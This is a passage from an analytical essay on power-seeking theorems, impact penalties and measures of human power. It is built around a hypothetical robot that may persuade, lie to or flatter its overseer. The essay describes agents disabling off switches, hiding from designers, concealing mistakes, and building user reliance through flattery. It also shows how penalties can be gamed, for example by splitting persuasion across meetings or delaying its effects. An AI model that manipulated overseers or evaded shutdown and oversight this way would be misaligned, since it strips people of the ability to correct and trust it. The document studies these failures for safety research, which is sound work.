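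This objection is more serious when the state includes people's minds, because minds add many extra states. Suppose the robot's shutdown routine lets it teach the overseer any one of 1,024 facts about birds before it switches off. There are now 1,024 final states with the robot off and three with it running, so shutdown is optimal for over 99% of reward functions. If the robot could also teach the facts after persuading the overseer, persuasion would again be optimal for 3/4 of them. Counting features avoids the problem only if whoever chooses the features leaves out bird facts.

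Another objection is that counting permutations ignores morality. Suppose an agent can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of the correct moral values would favour one of the last three, but Thorstad points out that this gives us no reason to expect a reasonably moral agent to harm her. In the building, the robot might be able to give the overseer an honest answer or send one of three manipulative messages, each instilling a different desire. Three quarters of the permutations would then favour manipulation. Adding preferences to the state strengthens this objection too, since each new goal state can add another way to manipulate someone, and the count ignores whether manipulation is wrong. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results may not be concerning if the AI's goals are aligned with human interests.

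Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), adds that language models already show considerable moral understanding. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. This is evidence that the model recognises an obviously wrong plan, but much weaker evidence about how a system would act after training had rewarded something else. Williams and colleagues' chatbots, for example, learned to manipulate users despite their earlier safety training.

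Thorstad also objects that the theorems prove the wrong thing. They concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Power could be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it, and agents could pursue it without going as far as permanently disempowering humanity. For example, most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it.

Adding preferences narrows part of this gap. When the robot persuades the overseer to leave it running, it removes a human check on its own behaviour, which is closer to power over people than a choice of rooms is. But the vote doesn't measure how strongly a goal favours persuasion or what the robot would give up for it, and changing one overseer's mind is far less serious than a catastrophe. Thorstad also reports an argument by Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might close off options, because it leaves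 fewer agents to interact with. The last row of the table supports this, since the robot has more final states when the overseer's mind can still change.

### Tarsney's limits on the prediction

Tarsney defends instrumental convergence but finds that it often makes no prediction. The defence assumes only that every permutation of a goal is equally likely, no range of goals has zero probability, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. But having more options in the permuted sense doesn't always make a choice more likely.

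In Tarsney's counterexample, one option gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other offers a further choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the first option's lottery into one of these two, so the second option offers strictly more. But an agent takes the first option if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and the second option if it prefers the second outcome. These preferences are equally likely, so the agent is equally likely to take either option. Tarsney proves that the second option would be more likely if its set of lotteries extended beyond the permuted copy in every direction.

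Some pairs of options can't be ranked without knowing more about the agent's goals. Tarsney's proof can be applied to an overseer who could end up with any of four attitudes. With one message, the robot can rule out any one attitude, leaving the other three equally likely. With another, it can raise the probability of any one attitude to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The table shows the probability that the overseer ends up with an attitude the robot likes.

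| The robot's goal | Rule out one attitude | Boost one attitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It likes three of the attitudes | 1 | 5/6 |
| It likes only one | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A robot that likes all but one of the attitudes should rule out the one it dislikes, while a robot that likes only one should boost that one. Permuting the attitudes doesn't change how many the robot likes, so the orbit doesn't determine which message is more likely. This limit matters more once the state includes preferences. A door is usually either locked or open, but most messages only make an attitude more or less likely, so the same limit will often apply to choices between kinds of influence.

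Predictions based on instrumental convergence are more reliable for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that most agents would find such power tempting unless they already had very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to pursue it. In a world of many competing agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power, instrumental convergence may have little predictive value. If outcomes include what people want, near-absolute power is harder to reach, because the robot would need reliable control over every relevant attitude as well as every room.

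Absolute power over a shorter list of outcomes is easier to get. In Tarsney's example, some friends order a pizza together, and each is so deferential that they would accept anyone else's suggestion. Each therefore has absolute power over the toppings without having taken any from the others. A robot could get the same kind of power over the three rooms by making its overseer equally deferential. The theorems would reflect the rooms the robot gained, but not whether the overseer had lost anything.

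## Whether impact penalties make manipulating an overseer costly

If many goals favour keeping or gaining options, designers can try to penalise agents for changing their options. An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward according to how much each action changes what the agent could reach or achieve. In 2018 researchers turned two of the option-based measures, reachability and attainable utility, into such penalties. A robot that persuaded someone to let it into a locked room might then lose reward for the extra access.

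### The formulas and their purposes

Krakovna and colleagues wanted agents to avoid unnecessary damage without anyone having to list every kind of damage in advance. A robot crossing a room should go around a vase, but a robot making an omelette should still break the eggs. They therefore give the agent

r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, β is the weight of the penalty, s is the agent's state, and s′ is a baseline state, the one it would otherwise have been in. Under relative reachability, d is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

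d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(Reach(s′; y) − Reach(s; y), 0)

Gains in reachability count as 0. Because the penalty averages over states, it grows with the damage. A simpler penalty that checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline state is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, had a different worry. Designers often specify a reward badly and correct it later, but the correction is useless if a factory robot has already broken the equipment. They wanted the agent to preserve its ability to pursue whatever goal it gets next, so they give it

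R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q(s, a; Rᵢ) − Q(s, ∅; Rᵢ)| / Σ Q(s, ∅; Rᵢ)

Here ∅ means doing nothing, the Rᵢ are auxiliary goals, and Q is the attainable utility after an action. The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals. Because of the absolute value, the penalty applies equally to gains and losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because, if doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides from its designers increases its attainable utilities, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding.

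The choice of baseline also matters. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the present with the starting state, their agent took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it is irreversible. When they compared the present with a world in which the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back to be smashed. Both groups prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that step. This avoids both problems, but the baseline then includes the effects of past actions, so a robot that has already won over its overseer incurs no further penalty for using the overseer's goodwill.

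### Experiments with vases, crates and off switches

Turner and colleagues tested their penalty in five gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. The agent had to do its task without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a human.

| Agent | Crate | Pacing human | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
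| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attainable utility penalty | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same, comparing only one step ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

As few as five of the random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar pattern with the off switch. With the baseline in which the agent never acts, agents disabled the switch when penalised only for losses, but not when penalised for all changes. The researchers add that penalising gains can also hinder desirable changes.

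None of these experiments included a human whom the agent could persuade. The humans were an obstacle, the destination of a pallet and a customer eating sushi. Turner's 2018 forum post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which introduced the attainable utility penalty, has an example in which a human may switch the agent off, but the agent can only disable the switch, not talk to the human. So although the results are good evidence about off switches and crates, they provide no evidence about manipulation.

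Later work has moved away from the original formulas. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies a penalty of the same form to language-model agents but replaces the attainable utilities with scores from weaker overseers.

### What manipulation costs in the building

The penalties are easy to work out for the robot in the lobby. It has one preparatory move, so doing nothing forfeits the chance to send a message. The auxiliary goals are reaching A, reaching B and reaching C, each worth 1 if the robot can do it and 0 if it can't, without discounting. The table shows the average change for attainable utility and the average loss for relative reachability. (The arithmetic about the building in this section comes from no published source.)

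| What the robot does | Open if it does nothing | Open afterwards | Attainable utility | Relative reachability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuades an overseer not to switch it off | none | A, B, C | 1 | 0 |
| Gets past a veto by asking honestly, lying or picking the locks | C | A, B, C | 2/3 | 0 |
| Turns a permissive overseer into a zealot for A | A, B, C | A | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Lies to a permissive overseer, with no effect on the doors | A, B, C | A, B, C | 0 | 0 |
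| Talks the student out of medicine | A, B, C | A, B, C | 0 | 0 |

If the vetoing overseer kept all three rooms shut instead of leaving C open, getting past the veto would cost 1 under attainable utility.

The attainable utility penalty does penalize manipulating an overseer for access, and the penalty is highest when the robot removes a decision to shut it down. Relative reachability does not penalize any such gains. Neither does the side-effect penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which also counts only losses relative to inaction. The zeros in the last two rows have a different cause. Attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes, and neither of those lies changes these options.

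An honest request costs as much as a lie that opens the same doors, and changing λ doesn't help. Let an honest request succeed with probability h and a lie with probability l, and let g be what the robot gains from permission. The expected changes in attainable utility are 2h/3 and 2l/3, so the two messages are worth

h × (g − 2λ/3) and l × (g − 2λ/3)

The robot sends whichever message works more often if the bracketed term is positive, and sends neither if it is negative. Therefore, no value of λ makes the robot ask honestly when lying would work more often.

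If the robot was going to A anyway, creating the zealot adds less to its total penalty than the table suggests. Entering A from the lobby carries a penalty of 2/3, because the robot can never leave and so loses B and C. If it converts the overseer first, it has already lost those rooms, so entering A adds no further penalty and the total is still 2/3. Turner also suggests using the agent's own goal as the only auxiliary goal. For a robot that wants to be in A, the penalty would then be 1 for getting past the veto but 0 for creating the zealot, because A was already open.

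A penalty can even discourage honesty. Suppose the robot has broken a vase, and the overseer would lock A and B on finding out. If the overseer won't find out unless the robot confesses, confessing incurs a penalty of 2/3 under both measures, and staying silent incurs none. If the overseer will find out unless the robot covers it up, confessing incurs no penalty, while a cover-up incurs a penalty of 2/3 under attainable utility and none under relative reachability.

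Turner's post lists concealment as one way an agent could game the penalty, because concealment reduces the impact of people's reactions. The proposed remedy is to block any action that doesn't leave the agent better able to achieve its main goal than doing nothing would. That might stop many strange tactics, but it wouldn't stop a robot that has to fetch parcels from room A from lying to keep the room open.

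### Adding people's goals and beliefs to the list

The obvious response to the zeros in the table is to add auxiliary goals about people. We can add four to the existing goals about the three rooms: "the student wants to be a doctor", "the student wants to be a monk", "the overseer thinks room B is safe" and "the overseer knows about the gas leak in room B". We assume that the robot can still speak later if it stays silent now, and that nothing it says can be undone.

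Both penalties for converting the student are now 1/7, because the robot can no longer bring about a future in which the student wants to be a doctor. Both penalties for telling the overseer about the gas leak are also 1/7, because the robot can no longer keep the overseer ignorant. If the overseer responds by locking B, the penalties for the warning are 2/7, twice those for the conversion. Yet most people would want the robot to give the warning and leave the student alone.

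So an impact penalty misses much manipulation if its auxiliary goals leave people out, but it also penalizes teaching and honest reporting if they include people. Weighting the goals could reduce the penalty for the warning, but someone would again have to choose the weights.

The larger list would also miss a conversion that the robot could reverse. Attainable utility measures what the robot could still bring about, so the robot would incur no penalty for the conversion if it could talk the student back into medicine later. Penalties on measured preference shift would still apply, because they count the change itself.

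Designers can also deal with lying through a separate objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an assistant five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to a human, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, limiting its impact, and doing its task. The impact term is a version of the attainable utility penalty for an assistant that is uncertain about the state of the world. The assistant satisfies the truth objective only if every statement it makes is true.

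Nayebi proves that in a one-round game where the assistant can send messages and a human can switch it off, the assistant's best policy is to wait for the human's decision and never lie. The truth objective rules out lying, but it would still allow the assistant to win the student over with carefully selected true stories about monastic life.

### The 2018 debate about neutral penalties

Turner's post starts from the idea that a bad impact is a decrease in people's ability to achieve their goals. Turner uses the agent's attainable utilities as a proxy for that ability, on the grounds that people's attainable utilities are complicated to define and the proxy leads to more desirable behaviour. The proxy also requires no knowledge of human values, which matters because the penalty is meant as a safeguard in case an AI system learns those values wrongly.

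In the comments, a critic gave another reason not to measure people's attainable utilities. An AI system penalized for any change in what humans can achieve would never help anyone. But the critic thought Turner's version had the same problem, to the extent that the agent's abilities resemble ours.

The critic claimed more broadly that no penalty can be neutral about values, prevent catastrophes, and still let the agent do useful things. Safety alone is easy to achieve, because if the task is worth at most 1, a penalty of 1.01 for doing anything makes the agent do nothing. The critic argued that this useless penalty met all but one of the requirements on Turner's list. An agent with a neutral penalty might also refuse to deflect an asteroid, even if it knew that people wanted it to.

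Turner replied that such an agent would still respond to human values indirectly. Shutdown would eliminate its attainable utilities, so it would avoid actions that might lead people to switch it off. Turner also thought it was too early to rule out every possible penalty after one person had worked on the problem for two months. The critic welcomed the effect of approval but pointed out that the proposal becomes less neutral the more it relies on that effect. The critic also admitted they could not prove the broader claim.

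The calculation with the honest request and the lie proves a narrow version of this claim. A penalty that depends only on which rooms the robot can reach can't permit a useful request while forbidding an equally effective lie. Approval helps only if the overseer discovers the lie. Turner recognises this limit in the post, predicting that an agent would do small bad things only when it was practically certain nobody would find out.

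### Penalties based on what people can achieve

Later researchers tried measuring impact by other agents' prospects. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) combined an agent's own reward with the future rewards that others could expect. The agent's behaviour ranged from self-centred to selfless, depending on the weights.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extended this to people who can't see everything and may therefore be mistaken. A robot cooks in a small simulated kitchen, and a human comes in afterwards. When the robot finishes, it receives an extra reward proportional to V(h, s), the reward the human can expect in state s after observing h. V depends on both h and s because the human chooses actions based on what they have observed, but the results of those actions depend on the actual state.

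The table shows how much worse off the robot left the human in five tests, under three versions of the robot's reward.

| Test | Allows for mistaken beliefs | Assumes the human sees everything | Ignores the human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human looks for dishes | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Human looks for cooking utensils | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Human looks for dishes in only one cupboard | 0 | 0 | never finishes |
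| Human relies on a wet-floor sign | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Human could find expired food | 0 | −8 | −8 |

In the first three tests, the robot that allowed for mistaken beliefs put things back where the human expected them. In the fourth, it walked around the sign instead of knocking it over. These tests come closest to the case of an overseer, because the robot's actions affect what the human believes. But the robot never speaks, the human's goals are fixed, and the researchers wrote the human's possible strategies by hand.

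In the expired food example, the robot closes a cupboard so that the human doesn't see the food, eat it and get sick. It keeps the human ignorant for their own good. By the same reasoning, a robot using this method would tell any lie that improved the human's expected reward. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't directly penalise false beliefs.

The robot gains when the human does better, which answers the objection that such an agent would never help anyone. Designers who want the robot only to avoid harm can cap the extra reward at what the human could have expected at the start. The drawback is that the robot needs to know what people might want, a requirement Turner wanted to avoid. Klassen and colleagues describe learning this as an important challenge.

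### Whether blocking large gains in power is enough

In 2020 Turner defended the agent-centred approach by conjecturing that AI systems with the wrong goals tend to cause catastrophes because they seek power. If so, a penalty only has to remove the incentive to gain a lot of power. It doesn't have to detect lies, because a lie that doesn't give the system more power can do only limited damage.

A theorem in the 2018 post offers some support. If the auxiliary goals include every goal a computer could evaluate, an agent can't improve its prospects for its own goal without changing its prospects for at least one other. Any manipulation that helps the agent would then incur a penalty. But the critic noted that this can fail for shorter lists of goals. If the robot's list covers only rooms, for example, a lie that gets it a bigger battery incurs no penalty.

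Slow influence is a harder test for the penalty. Suppose the overseer listens to the robot only at ten weekly meetings, and each message raises the chance that A and B will open by ten percentage points. The changes in attainable utility add up to 2 over the three rooms, the same as for one message that opens both doors at once, so splitting up the persuasion doesn't reduce the unscaled penalty.

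Spreading the influence over ten meetings reduces the scaled penalty that Turner and colleagues use. With a single decisive message, staying silent leaves a total attainable utility of 1, so the penalty is 2/1 = 2. With ten meetings, a robot that skips one can still use the others, so its total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.8. The penalty for each message is then 0.2/2.8, or about 0.71 for all ten.

At their default λ of 0.67, the robot loses 1.34 in reward for the single message and 0.48 for the ten. If permission were worth 1 to it, it would send the ten messages instead of the single one. If we assume that the robot stays silent at all later meetings, the penalty for the ten messages rises to 0.78, which is still less than 1.

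The penalty for influence is even smaller if the robot can try again whenever it likes. An overseer who would agree today would also agree tomorrow, so doing nothing only delays the robot by a step. With the discount rate of 0.996 from the gridworlds, the attainable utility of "be in A" is 249 with permission and 248 without it, because the robot could still ask. The penalty counts the ability to persuade as power the robot already has, so using it adds almost no penalty. In the off-switch test, by contrast, the agent lost its chance after two steps, so looking nine steps ahead was enough to reveal the gain.

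Delayed effects are another problem. Turner and colleagues' agents compared outcomes nine steps ahead, so a message that changes the overseer's mind after 500 steps would incur no penalty, even though a reward that far away still keeps 13% of its value at a discount rate of 0.996. Krakovna and colleagues handle delay better by comparing all later steps and giving distant ones less weight. If the penalty and the reward use the same discount rate, delay shrinks both equally, so the robot doesn't benefit from waiting. But this helps only if the penalty counts gains, which relative reachability doesn't.

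The 2018 version has a stricter limit. The task is worth at most 1, so the agent never chooses a plan whose total scaled penalty exceeds 1. This limit applies only within a fixed period, which Turner calls an epoch. When a new epoch begins, the penalties start again from zero and the overseer's changed attitude becomes part of the baseline. The agent doesn't plan beyond the current epoch, so it has no reason to spread its persuasion over several. But it may still find a little persuasion useful in each one, and over many epochs the overseer could change a great deal without the agent ever exceeding the limit.

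## Whose power changes when a person's goals are malleable

If the robot slowly wins over an overseer, it has clearly affected them. But it isn't obvious that the overseer has lost any power, since they may be perfectly content and getting exactly what they now want.

Suppose the overseer holds the keys to all three rooms, decides where the robot parks, and wants it in room B. The robot persuades them to want it in A instead, and they park it there. They keep all their keys. To score the overseer's loss we need a yardstick, meaning the goal or set of goals to judge by. It could be the goal they started with, the goal they have now, or every goal they might have. It also matters whether we score what the overseer gets or what they could get if they tried. (The arithmetic about the building in this section comes from no published source.)

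| Yardstick | What the overseer gets | What the overseer could get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The initial goal, B | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| The current goal, first B and then A | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| All three possible goals | 1 of 3 → 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 → 3 of 3 |

The overseer has lost everything when judged by their initial goal, but nothing by the other two yardsticks. Even the total loss is only in the outcome they get, since they could still put the robot in B but no longer want to. An option-based measure of the overseer's power therefore shows no loss by any of the three yardsticks, for the same reason that it showed no gain for the robot when the robot changed the student's mind.

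The last column changes if the overseer becomes so attached to A that they throw away the keys to B and C. They can then secure only one of the three possible goals, which isn't the one they started with. Judged by their current goal, they still haven't lost anything.

### Judging by the goals a person started with

The argument for using a person's initial goal is that an influencer can't then get a better evaluation by changing the person's goal. This matters in the example of Bob, the user whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. In the version for which Carroll and colleagues give all the numbers, Bob values each step with exposure at −100 and each step without it at 10 before he is converted. Afterward, he values them at 100 and −100.

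Over ten steps, constant exposure is worth −1,000 by Bob's initial goals, and leaving him alone is worth 100. By his converted goals, exposure is worth 1,000 and leaving him alone is worth −1,000. (These totals, like the other calculations from Bob's numbers below, are not in the paper.) Anyone who thinks the system has wronged Bob will probably want to judge its actions by his initial goals.

But the initial goal may be bad. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system met him, serving his initial goals would mean exposing him to conspiracy theories for ever, and drawing him back if he began to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They give the more realistic example of a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences once and then optimises for them. If the user endorsed unhealthy thought patterns at the start, the chatbot would encourage them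 even if the user was about to question them.

This measure also counts learning as a loss of power. If the robot warns an overseer about the gas leak in B and the overseer then moves it to A, the overseer has again lost all their power by this measure, even though the warning helped them.

### Judging by the goals a person has now

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget those instructions and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it holds the present Alice to her past self's wishes. The argument for using current goals is that the present person has to live through the present moment.

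As with long horizons, the problem is that converting Bob yields more than leaving him alone. Ten steps of exposure give −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, while leaving him alone gives 100.

The total also makes sense only if the two Bobs use the same scale. If the unconverted Bob had rated the first exposure below −800, leaving him alone would have had the higher total over ten steps. Carroll and colleagues point out that this allows a kind of strategic voting, in which each version of Bob could keep exaggerating his ratings to outweigh the other's and the process would never settle.

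The philosopher Philip Pettit has a more basic objection to using current goals. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination. A person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that someone is a kindly master who never uses it. So people can't free themselves by learning to want only what the master allows, because although they may become less frustrated, the master has as much power over them as before.

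Suppose someone confiscates the overseer's keys to B and C while the overseer still wants the robot in B. The overseer's ability to get what they currently want falls from 1 to 0. If the overseer then comes to want the robot in A, that ability returns to 1, although the keys are still missing. On Pettit's view, the change of goal has made the overseer content but not free.

Pettit argues that ingratiation doesn't make a person free either, because the master could withdraw the goodwill it wins. The robot would likewise have less freedom, in Pettit's sense, if a friendly overseer kept three rooms open for it than if it had its own keys to them. Yet its POWER is the same in both cases if the overseer is certain to stay friendly.

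### Eight objectives for a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI system could pursue for someone whose goals change. Besides Bob, they consider Derek, an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

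| Objective | Whose goals count | Bob | Derek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | the person's goals at each step | exposes him | leaves him alone |
| Final reward | the person's goals at the end | exposes him | makes him a poet |
| Initial reward | the person's goals at the start | leaves him alone | makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | the goals the person would have had without the system | leaves him alone | makes him a poet |
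| Constrained real-time reward | goals at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | current goals, looking one step ahead | leaves him alone | makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | one set of goals that the designer selects | depends on the selection | depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | all the goals the person could come to have | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |

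Derek's case shows that serving someone's initial goals doesn't protect those goals from change. The system makes him a poet because he initially wanted to be one, but this changes his goals so that he no longer does. By his new goals, he loses 10 at every step he remains a poet.

ParetoUD is the most cautious objective. The system may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction under every set of goals that the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that can't be made better under one set of goals without being made worse under another. In Bob's case, any exposure fails the test because the unconverted Bob would object. This protects him, but it also means that any set of goals the system could produce can be grounds for blocking an action. Diana is glad of her AI trainer's nudges once she has exercised, but her case has the same numbers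 as Bob's, so under ParetoUD the trainer doesn't nudge her.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. An agent following the constrained version of real-time reward, for instance, would do nothing in most of their examples.

These objectives concern how an AI system should treat a person, not how much power the person has. Bob never acts in the model, so he can't secure anything, whatever his goals. Measuring his power would require the same choice among his past, present and possible goals, as well as a model of what he can do.

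### Counting every goal a person might have

A measure that counts all possible goals avoids having to choose between the two Bobs. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose one as an objective for AI systems. For each goal g that a person might have, the system estimates the probability V(g) that the person would achieve g if they had it, allowing for their mistakes and for what they expect others to do. The person's power is then

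W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so the measure rewards reliability. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. With that value, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, while someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives nearly the same formula from axioms, except that goals a person reaches later count for less.

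The overseer with three keys has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, whether they want the robot in A or B. If they throw away two of the keys, they have 0 bits. The measure therefore reflects the loss of the keys but not the change of mind that led to it.

This insensitivity has an advantage, because an AI system that maximises W gains nothing by making people want things that are easier to get. W already includes both the easy goals and the hard ones. The system also doesn't need to know anyone's actual goal to be useful. Heitzig and Potham tested this in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way.

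When one person's power depends on what another will do, the measure averages over the other person's possible goals too. Heitzig and Potham average this way partly because goals might change at any time. But the averaging makes the measure miss influence on anyone's actual goals.

Suppose a colleague can enter only the room that an overseer opens, and the overseer's goal could be to open A, B or C. The measure weights these goals equally, so the colleague has a 1/3 chance of reaching each room. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, the colleague's power is log₂(3 × 1/9) ≈ −1.58 bits, which is negative because others control the outcome. The overseer actually wants to open A, but the colleague needs to get into B. If a robot persuades the overseer to open B, the colleague's chance of getting in rises from 0 to 1, but the measure stays at −1.58 because it still weights the three goals equally.

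The same thing happens if the robot turns the overseer against the colleague. The measure can detect other kinds of influence, such as teaching the overseer which key fits which door, because this changes how the overseer would act on a given goal. It does not detect a change in the overseer's goal alone.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests a compromise in which the system estimates how likely people are to hold each goal and gives likelier goals more weight. This would help the measure detect when the overseer changes sides, but it could also restore the incentive to change what people want. Suppose the overseer can get the robot into A for certain but into B only half the time, and the system is 90% sure that they want B. With ζ = 2, the weighted sum is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.325. If the system persuades them to want A and becomes 90% sure of that, the sum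 rises to 0.925. The overseer's measured power goes up by about 1.5 bits, although they can't do anything new.

Even without this compromise, the measure can reward deception about other people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that an AI system might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would stop them from cooperating. For example, two colleagues might each share their keys only if they think the other will. A robot could tell each that the other has already agreed, and both would gain access to more rooms. The paper suggests penalizing such false expectations.

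### Bystanders

A person can also lose power when an AI system helps someone else. Oberman cites *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) for the finding that an assistant built to increase empowerment can disempower bystanders. In the building, for example, suppose a colleague has the only master key. If the robot is trying to maximise the student's empowerment, it can take the key and give it to the student. The student can then enter three rooms instead of one, and the colleague can enter one instead of three.

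The obvious remedy is to count everybody. If each person h has power I_h in bits, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* combines them as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI_h), summed over all people h

where a larger ξ gives more protection to whoever has the least power. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each. Taking away one person's last bit lowers P however much the other gains, because the sum goes from 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 to something greater than 1. With ξ = 3, no gain shared among up to seven others could make up for it.

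This protects the colleague's access to rooms, provided the system includes the colleague in the sum, but it doesn't protect what the colleague wants. The paper also says it did not investigate people's ability to influence what others can achieve, so the case of the lobbyist who persuades a minister is still an open problem in this work.

### Losing power by relying on advice

In all these cases, the loss depends on how it is measured because the person's wants have changed. Oberman's model of reliance describes a loss that doesn't require such a change. In the model, a fraction ε of a person's behaviour follows an AI adviser's messages. Oberman gives the example of a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver still wants to reach the same places but could not find the way alone.

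Oberman defines power separately for the person and the adviser. For each goal u, the person's power is the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

W_u(x, ε) = max over the person's policies of min over the adviser's messages of the value of u

Here x is the state of the world. The adviser's power is the furthest it could move the pattern of states and actions, for better or worse, from what the person would do by default. The person's power needs a separate definition because it concerns what they can still secure.

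The person's power is measured by what they can guarantee in the worst case, which Oberman connects with Pettit's idea of non-domination. Suppose the adviser always recommends what the person would have done anyway. The person loses nothing in practice. But if they follow 40% of the advice, they can guarantee only what the other 60% of their behaviour secures, because they could not resist in time if the adviser turned against them.

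Oberman proves that as a person relies more on an adviser, the value the person can guarantee never rises for any goal, and the adviser's power never falls, as long as the adviser can recommend anything the person could do alone. Because the result covers every goal, it holds whether we judge by the person's initial goal, their current goal or all possible goals. Losses through reliance are therefore much easier to agree on than losses through changes in what the person wants.

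### When an adviser gains by building reliance

To find out when an adviser would build reliance, Oberman gives it a reward for approval. In each round it can send the most helpful answer it has, or a slightly less useful message that builds reliance, for instance by flattering the person. Flattery costs c in approval now and raises ε by η(1 − ε). Each unit of reliance then adds α to approval in every later round, because people who defer to the adviser second-guess it less. If reliance doesn't fade, the extra approval is worth

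αη(1 − ε) × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = αη(1 − ε) × γ/(1 − γ)

Flattery pays if this is more than c. For someone who doesn't yet rely on the adviser at all, that means

γ > c/(αη + c)

The discount rate γ sets how much later rounds count toward the adviser's reward. With α = 1 and c = η = 0.1, the threshold for γ is 1/2. At γ = 0.45, the best policy is always to answer helpfully. At γ = 0.55, the best policy is to flatter for two rounds, which raises reliance from 0 to 0.19, and to answer helpfully from then on. The adviser stops flattering because each flattering message adds less reliance than the one before. If reliance fades over time, the threshold is higher.

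The length of the relationship matters too. In Oberman's main example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task that they value at 1 and an easy one that they value at 0. Left alone, they always choose the hard task. The adviser's answers and its flattery both steer them towards the easy one, so they can guarantee only 1 − ε per round. Let α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, and suppose that reliance returns to zero after each session. A flattering message in the first round of a session with τ rounds brings in extra approval of

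0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … up to 0.95^(τ−1)) = 0.19 × (1 − 0.95^(τ−1))

This is about 0.097 for 15 rounds and 0.102 for 16. Since flattery carries a penalty of 0.1, the best policy includes it in a 16-round session but never in a 15-round one. The adviser has the same reward function in both.

The switch is abrupt, but the harm at 16 rounds is tiny. By the same formula, only the first flattering message benefits the adviser on balance, so reliance reaches 1%. If the relationship had no fixed end, the adviser would flatter for 64 rounds, and the person would then follow its advice 47% of the time. Both calculations use Oberman's numbers but are not in the paper. So the example is better evidence that a system's incentives can depend on how people use it than that the sixteenth round is dangerous.

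Checking the adviser at launch isn't enough, because a test that finds nobody relying on it yet is weak evidence of how much they will rely on it after a year of conversations. Oberman compares two alternatives. Resetting reliance every 15 rounds would remove the incentive to flatter in this example. A fixed cap on reliance would limit how much of the person's guarantee they could lose, but might leave the incentive in place.

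Neither safeguard reverses harm that has already happened. Suppose a person is in a good situation and the adviser keeps steering them towards a bad one they can't leave. Even if a cap keeps reliance at 1%, the chance that they are still in the good situation after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

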